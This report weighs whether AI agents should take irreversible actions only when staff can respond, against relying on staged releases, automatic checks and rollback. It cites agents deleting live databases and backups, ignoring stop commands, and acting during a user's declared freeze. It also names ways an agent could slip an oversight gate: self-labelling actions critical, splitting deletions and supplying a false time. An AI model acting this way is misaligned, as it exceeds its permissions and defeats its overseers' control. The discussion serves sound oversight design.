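# Timing irreversible AI agent actions to when humans can respond

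## Irreversible actions and the time people need to respond

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools that act on real systems, such as mailboxes, databases and payment services. Agents work at any hour, but the people who could stop or repair their mistakes mostly work in the daytime, and some mistakes become permanent within seconds. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to decide whether it may delete data, move money, change a live system or send a message when nobody is there to respond, or should wait until someone is.

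*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a user asking Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each receipt photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and enters the claim in the employer's expense system, checking the result of each step before taking the next. Each request the model sends to a tool is a tool call. Reading a photo changes nothing, but submitting a claim changes a record that other people rely on and may lead to a payment.

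A growing share of agents' tool use involves directly modifying outside systems, for instance by editing files or sending emails. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These estimates are rough because downloads do not show whether an agent called the tool.

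### When an action becomes irreversible

Few actions are absolutely irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on revising an agent's work while it runs, counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for its effect or if compensation would cost too much. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree, because the cost of compensation varies and usually rises with time. For timing, the important moment is the point of no return, after which nobody can undo an action's effect at acceptable cost.

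*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. Ordinary actions break these conditions at very different speeds.

A sent email becomes irreversible within seconds. Gmail lets the sender cancel a message for five seconds by default and 30 at most (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the message cannot be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The sender can still send a correction, which may be enough for a wrong meeting time but useless for a confidential attachment sent by mistake.

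How long people have to recover a deleted database depends on where its backups are kept. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with every backup on the same storage volumes, in roughly nine seconds. Those backups were gone before anyone could have responded. If the company had kept a separate copy beyond the agent's reach, staff could have restored the data for as long as that copy lasted, losing only what users had entered since it was made. But in their experiments with files and small databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring the saved version could wipe out legitimate work that somebody else had added after the agent's change. With good backups, a deletion may therefore stay reversible for days, but reversing it can destroy more work the longer people wait.

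The law can set the moment when a payment becomes final. Fedwire is the US Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a Reserve Bank has paid the receiving bank once it credits the money or sends on the payment order, whichever comes first. After that, the sender can ask for the money back, but its return depends on other people.

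A published secret is the hardest case because the harm comes from somebody knowing it. Deleting the page does not help once an outsider has read or copied it, and the owner may never learn whether anyone did. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. The material included passwords that programs use to log in to each other. For a while, an owner can still prevent some of the harm by cancelling such a password and issuing a new one, but there is no way to replace a leaked medical record.

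### The response-time condition

Response time is the time people need to notice a problem, reach the controls, understand what is happening and stop it. Measured from the moment the agent starts the action, a person can prevent permanent harm only if

*noticing + reaching + understanding + stopping < time to the point of no return.*

A failure in any one of these terms is enough to make the attempt fail. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a director of alignment at Meta noticed at once that an agent was deleting the contents of her inbox, and she understood the problem. But the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and by the time she got to her computer and ended the program, more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervening takes both the understanding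 to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. For that reason, "staffed hours" below means hours when people with the authority, access and knowledge to intervene are awake and at work, so an office occupied only by a night guard with no login doesn't count as staffed.

The sum is a cautious estimate because the steps can overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar sequence for AI accidents in general (detect, understand, decide, intervene). It notes that people can intervene without a complete explanation, and that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the fault.

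The time of day mainly affects how quickly people notice a problem and can be reached. It does not change an action's point of no return, so waiting for working hours helps only in some cases. Suppose a team needs ten minutes to respond by day and ninety at night. Day or night, the team would be too late to stop an email that the sender can cancel for only 30 seconds, but could recover a deletion with a week of separate backups. Waiting for daytime makes a difference only if the action's point of no return falls between ten and ninety minutes. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on how many consequential actions fall in that gap and how wide the gap is in real organisations.

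Recorded incidents suggest that the time people have to respond is often too short at any hour. Wang and colleagues classed 60 of their 695 incidents as "no timely intervention", meaning that the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of the 60, the agent led the work and a person only delegated, approved or observed. The incidents come from public databases of reported failures, which leave out mistakes that somebody caught in time, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often this kind of failure happens.

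### Process safety time

Chemical engineers have worked with the same inequality for decades. They call the right-hand side process safety time, which is the period between a failure in a plant or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) takes this definition from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, and divides the operator's side into "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". An alarm counts as protection only if the time to manage the fault is less than the process safety time.

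Their first estimate is a simple division:

*process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change.*

One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a gas compressor whose alarm sounds at 80°C and whose design limit is 120°C. If the temperature climbed by four degrees a minute, the operator would have ten minutes to respond. They then simulated this and two other faults in the same plant. In all three, the time available fell well below the minimum of 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for a safety alarm that relies on a human response. They concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safeguard in any of them, however attentive the operator. Faults that develop this quickly need an automatic shutdown.

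The division measures time from the alarm, whereas the definition measures it from the failure, so the two differ by the time the instruments take to detect the failure. Engineers also get this wrong. A member of the IEC 61511 committee said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that people often misuse the term, and that the committee was adding a separate term, "maximum equipment response time", to the next edition.

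Two habits from this field carry over to agents. Engineers plan for the slowest response. The controller manual *Configuring the safety program* requires the maximum response time, rather than the typical one, to be shorter than the process safety time. For a team that supervises agents around the clock, the slowest response may well be the one at four on a Sunday morning. Engineers also limit how much they rely on people. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, accepts in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that an operator's response to an alarm can form part of a safety function, but asks for more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm needs. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) adds that designers can estimate human performance but not calculate it.

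The comparison is imperfect, and most of the differences make it harder for people to respond to an agent in time. A plant operator sits in front of the controls and can reach them almost immediately. Engineers can also work out beforehand how fast conditions in a vessel can change, while an agent may read files for an hour and then delete them in one call.

### Preventing harm and shortening recovery

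Even when the condition isn't met, people on hand may still be worth having. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood of harm or its severity, which are separate benefits. People must respond before the point of no return to prevent the harm, but they can still shorten the recovery if they arrive while the damage is growing or while recovery is still possible.

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had an outage that engineers could fix but were too slow to prevent. No AI agent was involved, but the failure spread at the speed of modern automated systems. According to Google's own account, which the ticketing company Ventrata reprinted for its customers, a policy change containing blank fields reached every region within seconds and sent a central service into a loop of crashes. Engineers were investigating within two minutes, which was very fast but still too late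 to stop the change from spreading. They found the cause within ten minutes, had an off-switch ready after about 25, and finished rolling it out within 40, when service began to return, smaller regions first. The quick response still limited the harm, which grows for as long as an outage lasts. If the engineers had noticed an hour later, customers would have been without service for roughly an hour longer.

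Other harms are complete the moment they occur, so a quick response helps much less. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was meant to clear one project's cache but instead erased a user's whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts at recovery largely failed, so it made little difference how soon the user found out.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that human operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point". It also makes whoever controls the environment responsible for both halting the agent and undoing the effects of its actions. It is reasonable to require a design that lets operators stop an agent at any point, but they can reverse an action only if it can still be undone.

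### How often agents take irreversible actions

The main measurement is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which outside developers run Claude. Claude then classified each call based on its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far. Of these calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and a typical example was an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

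On these figures, a rule about irreversible actions would not affect most of an agent's work. But the 0.8% is a share of calls, and one task can take hundreds of them. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so that many agents make none and a few make them often. The sample is also weighted towards long programming sessions with repeated file edits, which are mostly easy to undo.

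The figure for human involvement is an upper limit. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels were nearly always right that no human was involved, but sometimes wrong that one was. People can also be involved without reviewing actions closely. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number of requests grew. The data cover one company's models over a few months. They cannot separate real actions from tests, and they can miss a review that happens later in a customer's own systems. The published figures also leave out the information most needed for a decision about timing, which is what time of day a call ran and how fast anyone could have stepped in.

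There is no settled definition of an irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 agent tools, about 21%, in their most severe class, which includes any tool that discloses content to outsiders. This is a share of available tools rather than of tool calls, so it does not contradict Anthropic's 0.8%. But the labels were drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a selection with an AI's suggestions available, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more severe. It is also hard to tell from public documents how well prepared operators are. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 papers and technical documents about agents and found only six that showed clearly where a person or a rule could halt an action, and two that showed clearly how to recover from one. Operators may have controls that they do not publish.

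### The controls and the dispute

Several controls bear on when an agent's action takes effect:

- An action window is a set period in which a class of actions may start; outside it they wait.
- A change freeze is a period in which nobody may change live systems except in an emergency.
- A hold is a delay between ordering an action and its taking permanent effect, during which someone can cancel it.
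- An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person agrees to it, and it has to come before the payment or the message goes out.
- A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.
- Rollback returns a system to its state before a change, and operators often pair it with automatic checks that trigger it.

These safeguards affect different parts of the inequality between the time people need to respond and the time before an action becomes irreversible. Action windows ensure that someone is available, which shortens the time needed to notice a problem and reach the right person. A hold delays the point of no return. Circuit breakers and automatic rollback make the first response without people. If nobody is awake to answer an approval gate, the action waits until someone is, so the gate acts as an action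 window even if its designers didn't intend it to.

People disagree about whether agents should take consequential or irreversible actions only during staffed hours, or whether automatic checks, a hold or a circuit breaker can make those actions safe enough at any hour. Waiting can also cause harm, most clearly when it delays protective actions, which limit harm already under way, such as isolating an infected machine or freezing a suspicious payment. If a rule kept an agent from doing either until nine in the morning, the harm could spread all night.

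## The case for acting only in staffed hours

An agent's permissions usually depend on whom it is working for and what it is trying to do. The case for staffed hours is that permissions should also depend on the time. If an agent starts deleting the wrong customer records at eleven on a Tuesday morning, someone may notice and stop it before it finishes. If it makes the same mistake at three on a Sunday morning, it may carry on until Monday. The chance of error is the same, but the expected harm is greater on Sunday. An organisation could therefore reasonably let the agent delete records on Tuesday morning but make it wait if the task comes up early on Sunday.

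A simple inequality makes the argument precise. Waiting for staffed hours is worthwhile when

*chance of error × (harm if people respond at night speed − harm if they respond at day speed) > cost of waiting.*

Suppose again that a team needs ten minutes to respond by day and ninety at night, and that a faulty job does £1,000 of damage for every hour it runs. A fault at night then costs about £1,333 more than the same fault by day. If one job in a hundred is faulty, running a job at night adds about £13 to its expected cost, so the job should wait if waiting costs less than that. If the harm is complete within seconds, running the job at night adds nothing to its expected cost, because the team couldn't respond in time by day either.

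The argument assumes only that people can respond sooner during staffed hours. It holds even if agents make no more mistakes at night and nobody watches them by day. It is most persuasive for faults that nobody foresaw, because an automatic check covers only what its designers thought to measure, while an engineer who is awake can investigate an unexpected problem and improvise a repair. An organisation that cannot list the ways its agent might go wrong therefore has a good reason to limit the agent's riskier actions to hours when an engineer is available.

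### Deployment windows at Amazon Web Services

The best-documented example comes from software deployment, or putting a new version of a program into live use. Clare Liguori, a principal engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described the company's practice in a June 2020 article. AWS (2021) reprinted it in comments to NIST, the US standards agency.

Like an agent's actions, AWS's deployments usually run with nobody watching. After a colleague reviews each code change, an automated pipeline tests it, releases it to a small share of machines and then deploys it worldwide in stages, rolling it back automatically if alarms go off. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

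Even with all these checks, AWS allows each pipeline to start deployments only during set time windows, which exclude nights, weekends and office holidays. Liguori explains that on-call engineers take longer to engage at those times. An automatic rollback does not always fix everything, so somebody may have to finish the repair by hand. During business hours, the on-call engineer's colleagues are also at work and can help. The windows also spare engineers some calls at night.

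Somebody is always on call at AWS, so the difference at night is only that the response is slower. AWS says elsewhere in the same submission to NIST that the engineers who wrote the code are available within minutes around the clock. AWS still plans around the difference, and an organisation with nobody on call at night has more reason to do so. But Liguori gives no figures for the difference and does not compare results with and without time windows, so the article is weak evidence of how much harm the engineers prevented, though it is good evidence of what experienced engineers chose.

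Many AWS teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons, because some faults take hours to surface. A change released at four on a Friday may look healthy until the evening, when the on-call engineer has gone home for the weekend. The window therefore has to close some time before the staff leave:

*latest start = end of staffed hours − time for a fault to surface − time to respond.*

If faults can take three hours to appear and one hour to repair, an action must start by 13:00 for staff to finish the repair before they leave at 17:00. When a fault takes longer than a working day to appear, no start time is early enough for a same-day repair. AWS's pipelines typically wait at least twelve hours after deploying to the first group of regions before deploying to more, so a change released in the morning is still under observation that night. Excluding Friday releases at least keeps a new change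 from spending its first two days live over a weekend.

Liguori also warns against making windows too narrow. Changes pile up while a window is closed and then go out together, so one of them is more likely to cause trouble when the window opens. In AWS's experience, its windows keep these bundles small. Agents could produce much larger bundles because they do not stop working in the evening. A window from nine to five on weekdays is open for 40 of the week's 168 hours, so an agent working at a steady pace would reach about three quarters of its consequential actions while the window was closed.

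Urgent work can still go ahead, because developers can override the pipeline's blocks when they need a deployment to recover from a serious fault. Mark Mansour, an AWS manager, writes in *Going faster with continuous delivery* (Amazon Builders' Library) that teams can also override time windows. For an urgent security fix, a team may shorten the observation periods too. AWS then requires its principal engineers to scrutinise the change, limits other changes in the pipeline and has people watch the deployment, so the urgent change gets more human attention than a routine one.

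### Whether AWS has revised the practice

AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020), which announced Liguori's piece, calls the series "living articles", so AWS may revise them. In August 2024, AWS extended the practice to customers by adding a deployment-window check to CodePipeline, the service they use to automate their own releases (AWS, 2024). The example in its manual, AWS's *DeploymentWindow*, opens the window from 9 to 17, Monday to Friday.

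It is less clear whether AWS's own teams still keep the hours that Liguori described. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* includes a transcript of a talk by engineers from Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. The controls they described depend on the state of the machines, such as whether enough copies of the data are available elsewhere, not on the time of day. The engineers did not say whether the hours still apply.

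In 2026, after outages that disrupted customers' orders, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, NDTV reported. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that AWS was not involved in the outages and that only one of the incidents under review was related to AI. The measures NDTV reported did not limit the hours when engineers could deploy changes.

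### Quiet hours and change freezes

Low-traffic hours can be a sensible window too. The Amazon Builders' Library article reports that AWS teams generally deploy only in business hours, while other Amazon teams prefer times of low customer traffic. AWS's *Continuous integration and continuous delivery* also advises customers to consider low-demand hours, when a rollback would disturb the fewest people.

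These rules favor different times of day because one reduces the number of people an outage affects each minute and the other reduces how long it lasts. The harm from an outage is roughly those two numbers multiplied together. With the response times in the example above, an outage at night lasts nine times as long, so night is the better time only if traffic falls below a ninth of its daytime level. Many of the harms an agent can do don't depend on traffic. Deleting an archive or paying the wrong supplier does about as much harm at three in the morning as at noon, so acting in quiet hours has no benefit to offset the slower response.

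A holiday change freeze can block changes for a week or more, mainly to protect busy periods rather than to ensure that staff are available. An online shop might forbid changes around Black Friday, the November sales day, because each minute of failure would lose it more sales than usual. Even if all its engineers were at work at noon that day, the freeze would stop an agent from altering the shop's systems, while a staffed-hours rule would allow it. On an ordinary Sunday in February, with no engineers working, the staffed-hours rule would block the same change and the freeze would not apply.

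Amazon appears to keep rules for busy periods separate from rules for thinly staffed ones. In a question on AWS's forum, *Does codepipeline support actions for timed windows on blocked days?*, a user with an AWS badge asked how to pause releases on "blocked or restricted" days, as the company's internal pipelines do. Some freezes serve both purposes, because a shop may have heavy traffic and few staff over Christmas. An organisation that faces both risks needs both rules, and should record which one stopped an action, because extra staff would solve only the staffing problem.

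### The rule for trading algorithms

Financial law has come closest to making machine activity depend on human attention. Article 16 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time "during the hours it is sending orders to trading venues", including trading that clients do under the firm's trading code.

Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk-control function must do the monitoring. The risk-control staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must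 also periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

Article 16 lets a firm choose its trading hours, as long as staff are monitoring whenever it trades. A firm can trade at three in the morning if it pays for a night shift. Otherwise, it must stop sending orders when its staff go home.

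A similar rule for agents would be fairer than a fixed nine-to-five window, which penalises organisations whose staff are awake at other times. A company with teams in London, San Francisco and Singapore, each working from nine to five, would have somebody on duty all 24 hours of a winter weekday, so its agents could act day and night as long as each team could stop them.

The five-second limit applies only to the alert. An algorithm can send many orders before staff act on the alert, so the regulation also requires automatic limits that block faulty orders before they reach the market. Human monitoring is a second line of defence, but the law still does not let firms trade without it.

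ESMA, the EU's markets authority, says in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading is still algorithmic when a trader authorises orders before they go out, because the algorithm has chosen the price, timing or size. Some firms that trade this way may argue otherwise. By the same reasoning, an hour does not count as staffed if a night worker clicks "approve" on an agent's payments without being able to judge them, because the agent has still made the decisions.

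ESMA also expects a firm that outsources its algorithms to keep an unconditional power to suspend them, without the supplier's consent or help. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which many organisations will buy from a supplier. If only the supplier can stop an agent, the organisation would have to limit the agent's irreversible actions to hours when the supplier has staff available.

### What official guidance on AI asks for

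Article 14, the EU AI Act's main rule on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to intervene, interrupt the system with a "stop" button, and override or reverse its output. According to ESMA, the Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so Article 14 does not cover it.

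Article 14 does not specify hours for oversight. Its requirement for oversight while a system is in use resembles Article 16's monitoring while a firm sends orders, but Article 14 governs design. A provider can satisfy it by building a good stop button, even if a customer later runs the system with nobody on duty to press it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify when those people must be available.

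Many agents fall outside these rules. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sorted common types of agent by the laws that apply to them. Recruitment agents are high-risk, as are finance agents that assess creditworthiness. The main duties for coding agents concern transparency and product security, so Article 14 would usually not cover a coding agent that deletes a company's live database. Nannini and colleagues add that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a working draft.

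The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for operators to be able to stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, but its principles on interruption and oversight do not mention hours. Taken literally, this would require either a night shift or an agent that sits idle overnight, since nobody can reverse an action at three in the morning if nobody is there. The consensus places human decisions at set points in the agent's work, according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, but does not draw this conclusion about staffing.

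AWS's advice on agents also leaves out the hours that its own engineers observe. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers:

- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and go ahead without anyone's involvement.
- Notify actions carry medium risk, and go ahead while an operator is kept aware of them.
- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and need a person's explicit agreement.

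AWS recommends that an unanswered approval request pass to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default after a set time, so that the agent does not stall indefinitely. For most irreversible actions the safe default is not to act, so the approve tier already limits them to times when someone can respond. The middle tier, notify, is weaker because an operator who is asleep when the agent acts at three in the morning learns of the action only on waking, so it is in effect autonomous for several hours. A staffed-hours rule would fix this by moving notify actions into the approve tier whenever nobody is on duty.

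Security agencies are more cautious still. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice would not let an agent take most of the disputed actions at any hour. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended having a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

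### A proposal for agents' working hours

In a May 2026 post on tianpan.co, Tian Pan proposes limiting some agent actions to set hours. Pan describes a support agent that correctly refunded a duplicate charge and sent the customer a confirmation at 3:14 a.m. The customer woke, assumed somebody had stolen the card details, and opened a fraud case with the bank before anyone at the company was awake to explain. Pan does not name the company, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

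Pan divides an agent's work into "anytime work", such as reading data, preparing drafts and updating internal records, and "daylight work", which interrupts a particular person or creates an expectation of them. The agent does anytime work around the clock but holds daylight work for suitable hours unless it is urgent. It has to label each daylight action as critical, same-day or routine. The agent can still work productively for much of the night by preparing what will go out in the morning.

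The scheme protects the recipient's sleep more than the organisation's ability to respond, and these aims can conflict. Deleting internal records disturbs nobody, so an agent could do it at any hour under Pan's test, even though it may be the action that most needs an engineer nearby. To prevent irreversible harm, the test should be how hard an action is to undo. Pan's division between preparing an action and carrying it out is still useful because it greatly reduces the work that has to wait.

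### Enforcing a window

An agent may not obey an instruction to stop at five o'clock. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives, and Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze that its user had declared. The check therefore has to sit outside the model, between the agent's decision and the tool that carries it out, which is where AWS and Pan both put it. When the agent requests a consequential action, this gate checks the type of action, the time and who is on duty, then either allows the action or queues it.

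The gate works only if there is no way around it. An agent that holds its own password for a database can delete records without asking, so the gate should hold the password instead. Amazon S3 applies a similar principle to its storage machines. The engineers explain in Kazuya's transcript that both people and automated systems must reserve a machine before doing any maintenance on it, even in an emergency. If the safety checks fail, the person or system has to request the machine again later.

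The gate also needs a clock that the agent cannot change. If the gate took the time from the agent's request, or from a machine the agent administers, a confused or manipulated agent could act outside staffed hours by supplying a false time.

Time zones cause more ordinary mistakes. The relevant zone is that of the people who would respond, which may differ from that of the server or the customer. Requiring office hours for both sides can leave no window at all, since nine to five in London does not overlap with nine to five in Tokyo. The software company Hornbill advises against fixed offsets from universal time, because a window set to +00:00 runs an hour late during the seven months of British summer time, so a ban on releases after 16:00 would start at 17:00 local time.

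*Maintenance window scheduling and active period options*, from AWS, uses named time zones such as Europe/Berlin, which adjust automatically when the clocks change. AWS points out in its manual for deployment windows that abbreviations are riskier, because CST can mean the standard time of the central United States, China or Cuba. If a customer sets no zone, the rule uses universal time, so a nine-to-five window for a team in Brisbane would run from 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. local time. Clock changes can also leave gaps in coverage between teams. In summer, the company with offices in London, San Francisco and Singapore would have nobody on duty for one hour each day, because Singapore does not change its clocks.

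A schedule shows only when people are supposed to be at work. AWS's deployment rule has fields for the schedule and time zone, but none for holidays or staff. Its Monday-to-Friday example would treat Christmas Day 2026, a Friday, as an ordinary working day. Adding a list of public holidays would fix that, but the schedule still wouldn't show when the only person who understands the system is ill.

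A live roster is therefore better than a calendar. The person on duty checks in at the start of each shift, and the gate confirms that they have the login and the authority to stop the agent. Occasional test calls, like the contact tests in Article 16, show whether the person answers. The gate should also close when the staff are busy with another emergency, much as AWS's pipelines do not start a deployment while a serious alarm is active. If the roster is unavailable, the gate should treat the hour as unstaffed. CodePipeline customers could build such a check now, because AWS lets them add their own code to release conditions.

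A long task can start during staffed hours and reach an irreversible step after they end. AWS's windows govern only when a deployment may start, which suits a pipeline that moves in known stages. But an agent that begins a clean-up at 16:30 may reach its first deletion at 19:00, and a permission granted at the start would still cover it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same weakness as a security risk, because an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" if the system checks permissions only at start-up. Checking permission at every consequential call deals with both problems. The agent can keep reading, drafting and testing all evening, and has to stop only when it reaches a step that needs staff available.

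Stopping halfway can be dangerous too. An agent moving records between two databases might pause with half of them in each. The gate should treat such a sequence as one action and let it begin only if it can finish with enough time left for faults to surface and people to respond. Actions that waited overnight need to be checked again in the morning, because a colleague may have edited the file the agent was going to delete, or a customer may have paid the bill it was going to chase.

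Someone must be able to override the staffed-hours limit in an emergency, but it should not be the agent. According to AWS, a user who starts a release in CodePipeline can override most conditions when starting it, so a team that lets agents start releases must make sure they cannot use the override. Pan's scheme has a similar gap, because an agent can get through the gate by labelling its own action critical. Pan requires the agent to give a reason, which helps people find abuse afterwards but does not prevent it. A safer design would use the label to wake a person, who then decides whether to allow the action.

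ESMA's guidance on trading limits offers a stricter model. It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which neither the trader nor the trading desk can override. Changing a hard block requires a review that involves risk-management and compliance staff. Traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. An agent could similarly split a large deletion into many small ones that each look harmless, so the gate should check both each request and the total of what the agent has done overnight.

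An engineer who opens the window at night should stay and watch the action, as AWS's engineers do with urgent changes. The override is then consistent with the window's purpose, because someone is there to respond. An organisation can list protective actions in advance and let agents take them at any hour. The list should favour actions that are easy to reverse. If an agent freezes a legitimate payment overnight, for example, staff can usually release it in the morning.

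## The case for acting at any hour, with automatic checks and rollback

An action window limits when an agent can make a mistake, but it doesn't make the mistake smaller or easier to repair. Critics of such windows, many of them software engineers, argue that a team afraid to change its systems at night has unreliable systems or slow ways of repairing them, and that fixed hours solve neither problem. They would rather make every change small, check it automatically and keep it reversible. Software could then detect and stop a fault as quickly at three in the morning as at noon, so the fault would do no more harm at night.

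### How a staged release works

Suppose a coding agent rewrites part of an online shop's checkout, and the new version makes one order in five fail. If the shop gave every customer the new version at once, a fifth of all orders would fail until somebody withdrew it. In a staged release, only a few customers get the new version at first. A typical pipeline at AWS would handle the change like this:

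1. It installs the new version on "one box", a single machine or similarly small unit that serves at most 10% of the region's requests.
2. It monitors the box for at least an hour.
3. If no alarm sounds, it updates the region's other machines in batches, replacing at most a third of them at a time.
4. It waits at least 12 hours after the first group of regions before moving to the next, and at least two to four hours after each later group.

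If an alarm goes off at any stage, the pipeline automatically restores the old version. The same alarm pages the on-call engineer, but the rollback has often started before the engineer responds.

An alarm based on the shop's overall failure rate can miss a fault in the new version. If a tenth of orders go through the new version and a fault makes one in five of those fail, only 2% of all orders fail, so an alarm set to sound at 5% would not go off. AWS therefore gives the one box its own alarm, which would register a failure rate of 20%.

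The harm done before a rollback is roughly

*share of orders exposed × share of those that fail × time until rollback.*

If detection and rollback together take 10 minutes, the shop loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2 minutes' worth of orders. If it had instead released the change to everyone and relied on engineers who need 10 minutes to respond by day and 90 at night, it would have lost 2 minutes' worth of orders by day and 18 at night. The staged release does less harm at night than the full release does by day, even with every engineer at work. For faults that an alarm can catch, automatic checks and rollback can therefore matter more than the time of release.

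### The argument against freezes

Charity Majors, a co-founder of the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, made one of the best-known cases against banning Friday releases. Majors (2019) writes that teams usually fear Friday releases because their releases often break, their tests and monitoring are poor, or recovery takes hours. These problems exist on other days too, and a ban gives the team less reason to fix them.

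The ban also creates problems. If developers can't add code on Fridays, the team loses a fifth of its week. If they keep adding code and only the releases stop, Monday's release combines changes from several people, who have forgotten some of the details by then. Majors reports that the worst outages of her career all followed holiday freezes.

Bundling changes into one release mainly makes faults harder to trace. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release with 20 changes has about a 33% chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁰). Releasing the 20 changes separately would produce the same number of faults on average, unless the changes interfere with each other. But when the bundled release fails, engineers have 20 changes to investigate, and may have to withdraw 19 good ones along with the bad one.

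Freezes can also encourage teams to rush to finish work beforehand, and they tend to grow. Glyph (2023), in *Safer, Not Later*, caricatures a company that first bans Friday releases, then all releases in December, and then adds Thanksgiving, Diwali and Halloween until the freeze begins on 10 October. Teams lose practice during a freeze, and faults can build up in programs that nobody restarts. Majors (2025), in *On Friday Deploys*, bets that a team used to daily releases will see something break if it stops for two weeks. She recommends stopping developers from adding code during the holidays but still running the release process every day or two.

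Majors has a commercial interest here, because Honeycomb sells tools for finding faults in live systems, and in *Deploys* (Majors, 2019) she worries about sounding like a vendor. But in her 2025 post, she accepts that freezes before holidays, and even weekends, are probably sensible for teams that can't usually find faults before their customers do, and she thinks most teams lack the tools to do so. In her original post, she tells engineers not to release anything just before leaving work on any day, and not to release large features before a weekend when they won't be around to watch. She objects to replacing engineers' judgement with a fixed rule, but not to having somebody available.

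### Evidence on speed, size and freezes

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, supplies much of the data that opponents of freezes cite. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers and called the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth", because two groups of teams, with about 40% of respondents in total, released software both quickly and reliably. But another 15% worked in teams that were slow and stable, so a slow pace does not make a team unreliable. The answers are also self-reported, and skill may explain why some teams are both fast and reliable. Comparing fast teams with slow ones therefore can't show what would happen if a fast team stopped releasing at weekends.

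Few organisations work at the pace this argument assumes. Only 16% of DORA's respondents released on demand, several times a day, and about 24% released less than once a month. DORA also found that adopting AI increased both how much software teams delivered and its instability. To counter this, DORA's *Working in small batches* recommends changes that take hours or a couple of days to write, and warns against regrouping them before release. Changes that wait for a release window are regrouped in this way.

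AI tools may be pushing teams toward larger changes. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives 2026 data on 22,000 developers, in which the average proposed change had grown by 51% and incidents per change had more than tripled. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its figures don't show that larger changes caused the incidents.

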